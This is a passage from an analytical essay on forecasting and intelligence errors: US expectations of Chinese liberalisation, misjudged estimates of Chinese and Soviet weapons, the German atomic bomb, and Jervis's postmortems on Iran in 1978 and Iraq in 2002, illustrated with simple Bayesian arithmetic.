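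Johnston quotes the prediction and interprets it as a forecast of pressure on the regime from within society. His version of the quotation supports this reading, because in it Clinton expects the "spirit of liberty" to grow, which sounds like a change in attitudes. The official transcript has "sphere of liberty", which sounds more like what people are allowed to do, and that depends on the government. If "spirit" is a mistake, it is an old one, since Taiwan Communiqué (1997), a newsletter from the following month, also has it. With either word, the Berlin Wall is a strange comparison for someone who expects only attitudes to change. The newsletter also reports that the *New York Times* warned within days against basing a passive policy on Clinton's optimism.

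Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, replied to Johnston in The Japan Times (2019) with quotations that are less hedged. In 1993 Warren Christopher, Clinton's first Secretary of State, said that the United States wanted "a broad, peaceful evolution in China from communism to democracy". George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy predicted that China's leaders would come to see "social and political freedom" as the only source of national greatness. Brands doubts that officials could have said such things for decades without believing them. If they didn't believe them, he says, that would be a scandal in itself, because they would have misled the public about a policy they knew would strengthen a dictatorship.

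Brands also addresses the evidence that officials rarely pressed China on human rights. He agrees that they rarely did, but he thinks not having to was the attraction of the policy. If trade was going to undermine the Chinese system anyway, nobody had to spoil a profitable relationship by arguing about it. The low priority of human rights therefore doesn't show whether officials expected China to democratize, because neither an official who expected democracy nor one who cared little about it would have pressed for it.

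Berger is a counterexample, since he said plainly that trade was not enough. But if change needed outside pressure, and the United States applied little, officials had no reason to expect much change. In 1994, as Davis recounts, Clinton stopped making trade conditional on human rights after American companies lobbied him to do so. Anyone who accepted both halves of Berger's argument should have lowered their expectations that year.

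### What a hedge does to a forecast

An event can be "by no means inevitable" whether its chance of happening is 5 per cent or 90 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an optimist thinks engagement gives China a 30 per cent chance of opening up politically within 20 years, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 5 per cent. If nothing has changed after 20 years, someone who started out undecided between them should favour the sceptic by only about 4 to 3, because the optimist thought this outcome 70 per cent likely and the sceptic 95 per cent. If the optimist had put the chance of opening up at 95 per cent, the odds would be 19 to 1.

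So it matters a lot whether the officials meant their hedges. If they privately held something like the 30 per cent view, China's record does little to discredit them, and Friedberg's description of engagement as a gamble seems fair. But none of the officials quoted here gave a probability or a deadline, so nobody can say which view they held.

Defenders of the policy kept giving it more time to succeed. In *What's Your China Fantasy?* (Lampton and Mann 2007), a debate with Mann, the China scholar David Lampton called political opening a long-term expectation, "not a guarantee". Heer's 2022 reply to Friedberg in The National Interest is subtitled "It just hasn't succeeded yet". In ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?* (2018), a former US diplomat recalled asking foreign diplomats, journalists and Chinese activists whether China would have a year of dramatic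 political change, and which year it would be. They always said yes, but their answers about the year varied.

### Who held the belief?

Johnston limits his argument to the executive branch, so even if he is right, the critics could still be right about Congress, business and the press. Shambaugh, as quoted by Davis, says the "genius" of engagement was that it offered different things to different groups. Companies wanted a market, and Davis thinks support for the policy weakened largely because many of them became disappointed with it.

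The China specialists in the ChinaFile discussion differ in how they remember the belief. One admits having spent too long ignoring evidence of China's resistance to change. Another says that no serious supporter thought engagement would turn the Chinese into "Yankee Doodles". A third doesn't recall many colleagues talking about remaking China, but wants to reread articles from 1971 and 1976 to see how far they made convergence a goal. Rereading them is the right way to settle the question, because over time people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

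James Steinberg, Clinton's deputy national security adviser and later Obama's deputy secretary of state, agrees with Johnston that the policy did not depend on hopes of liberalisation. He writes in *What Went Wrong?* that it depended on the belief that a stable, prosperous China would serve American interests, while a weak and insecure one was at least as likely to be dangerous. Even if Johnston is right about democracy, officials were still relying on a strategic assumption about how a stronger China would behave, and that assumption is no easier to test.

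### Would another policy have worked better?

Johnston complains that critics never defend their picture of a world without engagement. They imagine the United States preparing to contain China two decades earlier. He thinks it at least as plausible that Washington would have faced a hostile, nuclear-armed China, shut out of world markets and more willing to help North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons.

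Steinberg tests the question on three decisions:

- **Tiananmen, 1989.** Harsher sanctions would probably not have forced reform, because party records show that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues saw reform as a threat to their survival. Steinberg thinks an earlier confrontation more likely.
- **WTO entry.** Blocking China would have meant persuading allies who wanted its market. Washington could probably have got a somewhat better deal by holding out, but Steinberg doubts that it would have saved many American jobs.
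- **Scarborough Shoal, 2012.** The United States helped to broker a mutual withdrawal, after which the Philippines left and China stayed. A firmer response might have made China back down. But China also backed down in 1996, when Clinton sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan, and some analysts think the experience made it more determined to build up its forces.

Steinberg concludes that a different policy would have been most likely to improve economic relations and least likely to improve human rights. He helped make some of these policies, and he defines a better outcome as more cooperation and less risk of conflict. Someone who would accept worse relations in exchange for a weaker China would judge the decisions differently.

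Johnston's gloomy alternative is as speculative as the critics' cheerful one. Friedberg, in *Getting China Right*, calls such disagreements "ultimately impossible to resolve". Johnston also answers a claim that his strongest opponents don't make. Brands, like Friedberg, accepts the decision to try engagement but objects that it continued for a decade after its limits were visible. The alternative to examine is therefore a change of course in about 2005, which neither Johnston nor Steinberg examines closely.

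Jude Blanchette, a China analyst, objects to the idea that the outcome was fixed from the start. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018), he argues that the party changed course in the mid-2000s. He points to Chinese officials and intellectuals who sincerely wanted reform, and to events that strengthened their opponents, such as the global financial crisis. He thinks that if Li Keqiang had beaten Xi to the succession in 2007, China might have taken a different path, though not necessarily a democratic one. But if the change began before Xi took power, a different leader might not have reversed it. Blanchette's argument also applies equally to Clinton's "inevitable" and to the critics' claim that engagement was bound to fail.

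### What nobody wrote down

Both sides could agree that no administration wrote down the assumption with a deadline, a measure and a point at which to give it up. A Hudson Institute review of Friedberg's book describes the strategy as "never fully and explicitly articulated". Without a written version, scholars are left arguing over whether Clinton said "spirit" or "sphere". His 1997 list came closest because it named areas in which to look for progress, but it did not specify how much would be enough or by when.

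"Engagement failed" has the same defect. The claim leaves out which aim failed, by what date, and compared with what other policy, yet the 2017 security strategy made it a premise of American policy. Zoellick objected in 2019 that officials were assuming cooperation had failed, and said, "Let's test that assumption."

The results of engagement varied by issue. Thomas cites a review by the economist David Dollar of eight issues on which Washington had worked intensively with Beijing. Dollar found that China had moved towards American preferences on climate change, nuclear non-proliferation, and trade and currency imbalances. It had behaved about as one would expect on development aid and intellectual property, and the policy had failed on market access, the South China Sea, and democracy and human rights. An official who enters AI talks knowing only that engagement failed would not know that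 the record was better on nuclear non-proliferation than on democracy.

The belief can also produce its own evidence. Zoellick warned that if Washington assumes China cannot play a constructive part in the existing system, it will push Beijing to build a separate one. American officials would then see that system as proof that they had been right. Checking whether they were would mean comparing issues on which the United States kept working with China to similar issues on which it stopped.

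## Estimates of rival weapons that were too low and too high

Estimates of rivals' weapons have been both too low and too high. People who conclude from the engagement record that the West trusted China too much may decide to assume the worst from now on. Weapons estimates are a good test of that rule, because they can eventually be compared with the actual weapons. American forecasters were slow to see some Chinese weapons coming in the 2000s, but in the late 1950s they hugely overestimated the Soviet missile force. During the Second World War, Allied scientists thought Germany was much closer to an atomic bomb than it was.

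### Four Chinese weapons

Staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, examined four Chinese weapons that people had called surprises. Their report, *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), compared public forecasts with the dates when the weapons appeared. It used no classified material, and "U.S. analysts" in the report generally means academics and journalists as well as officials.

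| Weapon | Forecast | What happened | Verdict of Chang and Dotson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan-class submarine | In 2003 the Pentagon expected China's attack submarines in 2010 to be of the existing Ming, Song and Kilo types | A photograph appeared on the Chinese internet in July 2004, and the first boat entered service in 2006 | Unexpected |
| SC-19 anti-satellite missile | In 2003 the Pentagon expected China to field such a system between 2005 and 2010 | China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in January 2007 | No surprise to the government, except perhaps the exact timing |
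| DF-21D anti-ship missile | No official public forecast; a private estimate in 2009 gave 2012 | A US admiral announced in December 2010 that it had reached initial operational capability | Speed underestimated |
| J-20 stealth fighter | First flight in 2012; no Chinese aircraft of this class before 2020, according to the defence secretary | First public flight in January 2011 | Speed apparently underestimated |

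The submarine is the clearest example of a weapon American analysts failed to foresee. It may also have had an engine that lets a diesel submarine stay under water for weeks, which they expected even less. Chang and Dotson mainly blame Chinese secrecy. They also report the objection that Chinese publications had openly discussed new diesel submarines and such engines, so anyone who followed those publications should have been less surprised.

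China's anti-satellite missile surprised only people outside government. US analysts, who watched the launches, knew of all four tests that China made between September 2004 and January 2007. They judged the programme much better than people who relied on China's defence white papers, which opposed weapons in space. Some outside commentators seem to have believed the white papers. As late as 2003 the defence journalist Theresa Hitchens saw little evidence that any other country had both the technology and the intention to threaten American satellites.

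The opposite happened with the fighter. In July 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, predicted that China would have no fighters of this class by 2020. That November He Weirong, a Chinese air force general, said on state television that the aircraft might soon fly and would enter service between 2017 and 2019. China's defence ministry announced that it was in service in September 2017. US naval intelligence had predicted in 1997 that it would enter service in 2015, which was too early, but by 2010 American intelligence officials were predicting 2017–2019. On the date of entry into service, which matters most, the officials were about right and Gates was wrong. Gates later said he had meant that there would still be a big gap in numbers.

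How far off the estimate of the anti-ship missile was depends partly on what counts as operational. "Initial operational capability" means the first units could use the weapon, but China had not tested it at sea against a moving ship. In July 2011 the chief of China's general staff said the missile was still in development.

Gates's forecast is the one most clearly tied to a decision. He made it in a speech defending his plan to stop buying the F-22, the American fighter of the same class, and production did end. He had other reasons too, and no war has tested whether more F-22s would have been worth the money. The effects of the other errors are harder to see. Chang and Dotson suggest that many decision-makers could not imagine anyone threatening an aircraft carrier. If so, the navy lost some years when it could have been planning for the missile.

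These mistaken estimates all reflected an outdated picture of Chinese industry. In 2001 *U.S. News & World Report* described "a decrepit industrial base and a risk-averse socialist bureaucracy", which had been a fair description of the 1980s. But China reformed its arms companies in the late 1990s. The companies that improved most were in shipbuilding and electronics, where the trade that was expected to open China's politics had brought in foreign know-how through civilian exports.

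Chang and Dotson add that many analysts underestimated how threatened China's leaders felt by the United States, especially after American carriers sailed towards Taiwan in 1996. Assuming the worst about Beijing's ambitions would not have corrected this mistake, because it concerned Beijing's fears.

Vice Admiral David Dorsett, then head of US naval intelligence, said Americans had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would be ready, though he also said many of their assessments had been on the mark. The Washington Times (2012) quotes Larry Wortzel, a member of the commission, asking whether there was an "inherent bias" in the analysis. These four cases can't show whether Americans usually underestimate China, because the staff picked weapons already known as surprises, which excluded any that arrived late or never. Even in that sample, the staff found "no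 universal trends".

### The disputed review of 2005

An earlier classified review was apparently harsher. According to The Washington Times (2005), a team working for the contractor Centra Technologies told the new director of national intelligence that US agencies had missed more than a dozen Chinese military developments in ten years. They included a long-range cruise missile, precision-guided bombs, a warship with a copy of the American Aegis combat system, and the Yuan submarine.

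The review blamed Chinese secrecy for the low estimates. Its main author, Robert Suettinger, had been the intelligence agencies' top China analyst until 1998, and unnamed critics said that he and his colleagues were excusing their own circle. The critics said government China specialists had played down the evidence for a decade because they wanted good relations with Beijing. If they were right, the hopes behind engagement also lowered the military estimates. An outside commission had reportedly made a similar complaint about the CIA in 2001, and intelligence officials replied that such reviews intimidated analysts and risked politicising their work.

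All of this comes from anonymous officials who had taken sides in the dispute. Bill Gertz, who reported it, had also written the 2004 article that Chang and Dotson cite for the claim that the Yuan caught US intelligence off guard. The two studies therefore corroborate each other less than they seem to.

### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The most famous overestimate began at a Moscow air show in July 1955, where American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and a year later the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that within four or five years Moscow could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection, reprints this account by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

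The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bison bombers in batches of ten. A small group of CIA economists checked this against the tail numbers that attachés had photographed. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. If the factory had been building in tens, each photographed plane would have had an even chance of having a number in the missing ranges. Seeing five planes in a row with numbers from the first half of a ten would be 32 times as likely with batches of five as with batches of ten, and seeing ten in a row about 1,000 times as likely. The Air Force objected that the sample was too small, which would be fair for two or three planes but not for a dozen.

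The economists won the argument about bombers, but analysts kept the figure of 500. They had reached it partly by working out how many American targets Moscow would want to destroy, and they kept that assumption about Soviet aims. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially crossed out "bombers" and wrote "ICBMs". CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that in December 1957 the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

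By February 1960 they had lowered their forecast, though not by nearly enough. Bird and Bird give the figures for missiles on launchers:

| Middle of | Joint estimate, February 1960 | Air Force estimate | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint estimate for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts understood the missile itself fairly well because they could track its test flights, but they wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The missile needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that crews could not keep in it for long, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. Analysts took the continued tests as a sign of deployment, but a country that wanted a better missile or a space rocket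 would also have kept testing.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimate. When he announced in February 1959 that mass production of missiles had begun, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. He later told his son that what mattered was that "Americans believed in our power", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

There was also evidence against a large force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, calculated from American experience that a programme of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody could find signs of them. But the U-2 spy planes had not covered most of the Soviet Union, so the estimators decided that a lack of evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. That caution was reasonable in 1959, but it meant they couldn't correct the estimate until they had a better way to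 look for missiles.

### How the missile gap ended

The CORONA satellite program first returned film in August 1960, and that one flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. In June 1961 the joint intelligence estimate for that summer was still 50 to 100 Soviet long-range missile launchers. The September estimate, reproduced as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25.

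Bird and Bird point out that only photographs of every possible site could prove that there was no large force. The analysts had good coverage of a little over half of the most likely areas. Even so, they would probably have seen part of a large force. If the Soviets had had ten more missile bases, scattered without regard to where the satellites had looked, the chance that all ten lay in the unphotographed half would have been about 1 in 1,000.

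By then Washington had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Some would have gone ahead anyway, so nobody can calculate how much the error cost. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. The controversy also led to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down the plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Powers's route would have taken him over two real missile bases, where he might have found evidence of Soviet missiles, but the flights ended with his capture.

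The September 1961 estimate also acknowledged a smaller error in the other direction. While the agencies were overestimating Soviet ICBMs, the Soviets had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The agencies had counted these launchers about right but had underestimated how many of the missiles Moscow wanted. Assuming the worst about ICBMs would not have prevented this error, because it concerned a different weapon.

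Part of the trouble was that until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, and politicians compared them with what the United States planned to build. When officials switched to what Moscow would probably build, senators accused them of changing the measure. Team B, an outside panel that reassessed Soviet strength in the 1970s, went back to judging a rival by what it could do. Intelligence agencies did the same in 1999, when they led a missile estimate with the warning that Iran "could" test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade, which it did not do. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks compares today's talk of a "deterrence gap" in regional nuclear weapons to the missile gap.

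### The German atomic bomb

Allied physicists had better reasons for fearing a German bomb. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the Nazi government. Many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Germans were also collecting heavy water, and the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction, according to The New York Review of Books.

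This fear was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb at a cost of about $2 billion at the time. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built up an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies took nearly two more years to find out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers that included letters to and from Heisenberg, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

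The Germans had made the opposite mistake. In August 1945 the British were holding Heisenberg and other German physicists in a country house and secretly recording them. Transcript extracts in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) show that the physicists did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed the authorities. He seems to have assumed that if his own group had not built a bomb, nobody had.

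The Manhattan Project continued after Goudsmit's discovery. It tested its first bomb eight months later, and the United States then dropped two of its bombs on Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up. He later wrote that he had joined only because he feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about German uranium research, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

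This is the best case for assuming the worst. In 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and being wrong might have meant losing the war. An expensive precaution made sense even if the danger was fairly unlikely. But someone also needs to decide what will happen to a precaution if the danger turns out not to exist, and few people on the project seem to have considered this.

The same question applies to AI. In 2024 the commission whose staff wrote the study of Chinese weapons called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes that any that is run should have a division to track rivals' progress and keep the option of stopping.

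### Why missiles were easier to correct than liberalisation

The missile error lasted less than four years, and analysts corrected most of it in three months. Rowen's 1996 forecast of a freer China did not fail until 2015, and scholars still disagree about who held the wider belief.

Agreement on what to count helped correct the missile estimates. The Air Force rejected the September 1961 estimate, but it still cut its own figure from at least 120 launchers in June to about 50, because photographs of empty sites made a high figure harder to defend. The argument about liberalisation had no agreed measure, so a believer could always cite a court reform to offset an arrest. The missile estimates could also be checked within a year or two, whereas Rowen's forecast was hard to test in its early years.

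Although missiles can be counted, before August 1960 nobody could see most of the places where Soviet missiles might be, so the US agencies argued about Soviet aims instead. The Air Force thought that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while most of the others thought that it would settle for less. Photographs from the CORONA satellites did not settle that argument, but the agencies no longer needed to settle it to estimate the current Soviet force. Satellites cannot provide the same kind of evidence about a political tendency.

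Analysts assessing Chinese AI can in principle count chips, as they counted launchers, though chips are much easier to hide. They have no similar way to measure Beijing's willingness to accept limits.

In September 1961, analysts forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, judging from the bases they could see under construction, and the true figure was 91. The analysts gave no number for later years. They had not yet had time to review that question, and they thought there was a good chance that the Soviet leaders had not decided their own plans for those years.

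## How reasonable analysts keep a wrong belief

Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap, but analysts seldom get such decisive evidence. In 1978 the CIA thought the Shah of Iran, an American ally, was secure in power, and within months a revolution had driven him out. In 2002 it thought Saddam Hussein, an enemy, was hiding active programmes to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but he had none. The agency was too relaxed about the Shah and too alarmed about Saddam, yet its analysts held on to both beliefs in much the same way. This supports the third explanation of the China record, that officials tested their beliefs badly whether those beliefs were reassuring or alarming.

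*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) examines both cases, Iran and Iraq. In late 1978 Robert Bowie, the CIA's head of analysis, asked Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states misread each other, for a postmortem on Iran. Bowie wanted lessons for future analysts, according to *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023). The study stayed secret for decades, and Jervis published it in the book alongside one on Iraq.

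He argues that analysts can weigh the evidence well and still reach a false conclusion. He found errors of method in both cases, but also found that most of the analysts' inferences were reasonable, which is more worrying than if they had been incompetent.

### The Shah's restraint

Protests against the Shah began to spread in late 1977. From January 1978 they came about every forty days, because mourners gathered on the fortieth day after each round of killings and some of those gatherings ended in more deaths. CIA analysts and the US embassy in Tehran expected the Shah to crush the movement if it ever seriously threatened him, because his army was loyal and he had put down large protests by force in 1963. In August 1978 CIA analysts wrote that Iran was not in "a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation".

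They also reasoned backwards from their belief that the Shah would crack down once the danger was serious. Because he had not cracked down, they concluded that the danger could not be serious. His restraint, which others might have taken for weakness, reassured them. Jervis does not think this was foolish, but he points out that they could get no early warning that the belief was wrong. The Shah's failure to use massive force in May did not show that he would hold back in June. Only his failure to act in a crisis that required it could refute the belief, and by then it would be too late to do much.

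The analysts' belief that the opposition would split had the same defect. In August the embassy suggested that a new prime minister and a serious anti-corruption campaign might win over the moderates. Within weeks a new prime minister had gone much further, and the moderates still refused to cooperate. Nobody seems to have revisited the August prediction, since the split could still come the next month. The two beliefs also conflicted, because force would unite the opposition and every month spent waiting for a split made force harder to use.

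Analysts mostly changed their minds in October, when strikes spread to the oil workers, because soldiers could clear a street but not produce oil.

Some of what the analysts needed to know was a well-kept secret. The Shah had cancer and hoped to hand power to his son. Jervis suspects that the Shah held back from mass killing partly because an army that had saved the dynasty that way would have dominated his son. The Shah's French doctors apparently did not tell even their own government about the illness.

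Other clues were in the agency's own files, where analysts in the 1950s and early 1960s had described a hesitant ruler who would probably fall. He survived, and later analysts were reluctant to underestimate him again. They also had little new information that might have changed their minds. The United States gave Iran's domestic politics a low priority because the country seemed stable, and it kept seeming stable partly because so little information came in.

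### Weapons that nobody could find

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programmes had been far more advanced than the CIA had believed, and that Iraq had worked hard to hide them. The agency did not want to make that mistake again. By 2002 it had only scraps of evidence, such as a purchase of aluminium tubes and stories that an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, had made up.

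Analysts explained the shortage of evidence by assuming that Iraq was good at concealment. According to a CIA memo on biological weapons, "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". When Saddam let inspectors back in that autumn, analysts attributed this partly to his confidence that they would find nothing. When overhead photographs contradicted one of Curveball's crucial claims, analysts explained the photographs as Iraqi deception. Jervis objects that the agencies treated concealment as a fact rather than a hypothesis to test.

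Jervis thinks analysts believed Iraq had banned weapons mainly because the idea was plausible. Saddam had used gas against Iran, he had money and trained scientists, and he had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. Analysts read each new report in that light. For example, when they intercepted orders to Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons, they took this as a sign of deception, although Iraq might have been trying to show that it had given the weapons up. Jervis says they would rightly have drawn very different conclusions if the same messages had come from Canada.

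So the estimate rested mainly on Saddam's past but presented its conclusions as if recent evidence had proved them. Jervis sees the same confusion in an exchange at the White House. After hearing the CIA's public case against Saddam, President Bush asked whether this was "the best we've got", and the agency's director, George Tenet, called it a "slam-dunk". Bush was thinking about the evidence he had just heard, while Tenet was thinking about how well the whole story fitted together.

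Jervis doubts that political pressure explains the mistake, because the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes. He is less sure about the last months before the invasion, when inspectors were visiting sites and finding nothing, yet neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), a review of the British inquiry into the war, lists this among the puzzles the inquiry left unsolved. Jervis guesses that by then intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped doing serious work on the question.

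### How evidence loses its force

In both cases evidence arrived that should have weakened the belief. Analysts missed some of it because they were not expecting it. In 1978 American diplomats were urging the Shah not to use force and reported this in their cables, while the CIA's analysts were predicting that he would use it. When Jervis asked the analysts about this contradiction, they were startled and told him they "had not even noticed it".

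Assumptions that nobody states are even harder to check. The Iraq estimates depended on the assumption that Saddam wanted in 2002 what he had wanted in 1990, and apparently nobody asked whether he had changed course, although there was reason to. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995 and told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard instead that he had described continuing programmes. Jervis could not find out who had spread the false version or why the agencies gave the true one so little weight.

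Analysts also counted evidence as support for their belief when it fitted every explanation. Iraq bought the aluminium tubes through intermediaries, and most of the agencies took the secrecy as a sign that it wanted the tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes were for artillery rockets. Iraq would have bought them secretly for either purpose, because UN resolutions also prohibited it from importing such tubes for ordinary weapons, and it often used front companies even to buy legal goods.

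A Senate committee criticised analysts for "layering", or building new estimates on old ones and leaving out the doubts. Curveball's reports were about biological weapons, for example, but they apparently also led the analysts of Iraq's chemical programme to raise their estimates and state them more firmly. Suppose that a conclusion depends on three earlier judgements, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. All three will be right only 51 per cent of the time, but an analyst who treats each one as settled will present the conclusion as nearly certain.

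Jervis defends part of this reasoning, because a dictator who is making one banned weapon is more likely to be making others, and several doubtful reports can together make a good case. But this works only if the reports are independent. Much of the biological case came from Curveball, so if he was lying, the chemical estimate also lost some support.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons as you would in its place. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have banned weapons, while he tried to get UN sanctions lifted. He told an interrogator that he had not regarded the United States as an enemy. American analysts had tried to see the world as he did, but they gave him the priorities they would have had in his place, and few of them would have risked an American invasion to bluff Iran.

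George W. Bush made a similar mistake when he predicted that China's leaders would come to see freedom as the only source of national greatness. Many Americans believe this about their own country, but their belief was not a good guide to what the Communist Party believed.

### Five crackdowns

Most of these errors are small when they happen, but they add up. In an example with invented numbers, two analysts in the 1990s both think it 80 per cent likely, or odds of 4 to 1, that economic growth is gradually loosening the Communist Party's control of China. Five crackdowns follow over the next two decades.

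One analyst estimates that each crackdown was 60 per cent likely if China was opening up and 80 per cent likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so after each crackdown she multiplies her odds that China is opening up by 0.75. Her colleague sees each crackdown as a passing setback that was almost equally likely either way, and uses a ratio of 0.95.

| Crackdowns so far | Belief with a ratio of 0.75 | Belief with a ratio of 0.95 |
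|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 79% |
| 2 | 69% | 78% |
| 3 | 63% | 77% |
| 4 | 56% | 77% |
| 5 | 49% | 76% |

After one crackdown the two analysts differ by only four points, but after five they differ by 27. Her colleague's judgment of each event is reasonable on its own. But multiplying his five ratios gives 0.77, which implies that a run of five crackdowns is 77 per cent as likely in a country that is opening up as in one that isn't. Her figure is 24 per cent. He would probably have given a lower number too if someone had asked him about all five crackdowns together.

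Jervis saw the same thing in the Iran case. He imagines an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke up the next summer. This analyst would have been amazed by the strength of the opposition and might have asked hard questions about the Shah. Colleagues who read the cables every day knew about the same events but changed their minds less. Jervis thinks they compared each protest with the previous few weeks and forgot what they would have expected a year earlier. He wanted analysts to write down predictions, mainly so they would notice when one failed.

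The CIA memo on biological weapons made a worse mistake than the analyst who uses 0.95. It treated fruitless searches as a sign of good hiding, which in effect gave them a ratio above 1. But if finding weapons would raise the odds that Iraq had them, finding none must lower those odds, if only a little. Suppose Iraq had hidden its weapons so well that any one search had a 1 in 20 chance of finding them. An empty search would then have a ratio of 0.95, and fifty independent empty searches would cut the odds to about a thirteenth of what they were.

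Fifty searches would count for less if the inspectors kept looking in the wrong places. They had time to follow up only half the leads Britain gave them, so some doubt about the searches was fair. Even so, leaving the estimate unchanged was hard to justify.

### The setbacks in China

China has had at least five such events since the 1990s: the cancelled township election in Sichuan in 1998, the media controls of the mid-2000s, Document No. 9 in 2013, the arrests of lawyers in 2015 and the end of presidential term limits in 2018.

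People who expected China to open up had an explanation for most of the events that seemed to contradict that expectation. Rowen saw the media controls as a phase in a cycle, and others blamed Xi for the later events.

Some of these answers were legitimate. Rowen's model allowed for a long lag, so a crackdown in the early 2000s was nearly as likely under his theory as under its rivals, and a likelihood ratio close to 0.95 was fair. But the model also predicted real progress by 2015, so a crackdown that year should have counted much more against it than one in 1998. An analyst who used the same excuse for both was no longer applying Rowen's theory.

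Blaming Xi also has some merit as an argument, because the arithmetic treats each crackdown as separate evidence. If one unusual leader caused the last three, they should count for less than three events, and perhaps for little more than one. But the hard line began before Xi took over, which weakens the argument.

Crackdowns also don't all deserve the same ratio. Document No. 9 was much stronger evidence than the others. If its ratio was 0.2 (another invented number), it alone would have lowered an 80 per cent belief to 44 per cent, a bigger drop than the five ordinary crackdowns in the table produce together.

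Someone who believes China is hostile can keep that belief through the same habit, by calling every concession a tactic, as the Iraq analysts did when Saddam readmitted the inspectors. Each explanation may be right, but a person who explains away every concession has stopped testing the belief, just like a person who explains away every crackdown.

### Less certainty, the same conclusion

Jervis doubts that better methods would have led the agencies to the right answer on Iraq. He thinks careful analysts in 2002 should have said that Iraq probably had active programmes, and perhaps a small stockpile, but that they were not certain. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

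The true story would have sounded absurd. For instance, Iraqi scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. Jervis found nobody who had proposed anything close to the truth before the war, even among the war's opponents or analysts in the Arab world.

Jervis's argument is convincing for October 2002, when the agencies wrote their main estimate, but weaker for March 2003, after inspectors had searched for months and found nothing. A new estimate then might have been much less confident that Saddam still had banned weapons, although Jervis says that no number of inspections could have proved he had disarmed.

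Better methods would not have guaranteed the right answer on Iran either. Most of the officials who saw the danger early had long thought the Shah was weak. A State Department official told colleagues, "the Shah is a coward. He ran away in 1953." Jervis doubts this was accurate, and he suspects the pessimists had wrongly predicted the Shah's fall before. They were right in 1978 because of what they already believed, and there is little sign that they had tested those beliefs any better than the optimists had tested theirs.

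For China, this suggests that better testing would have left many officials of the mid-2010s unsure about political change, like the analyst who ends at 49 per cent, rather than firmly sceptical. A government that puts the chance of such change at about a half may still have good reasons to trade with China, but it also has a strong reason to answer Mann's question about a rich and powerful one-party China.

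### Knowing how the story ends

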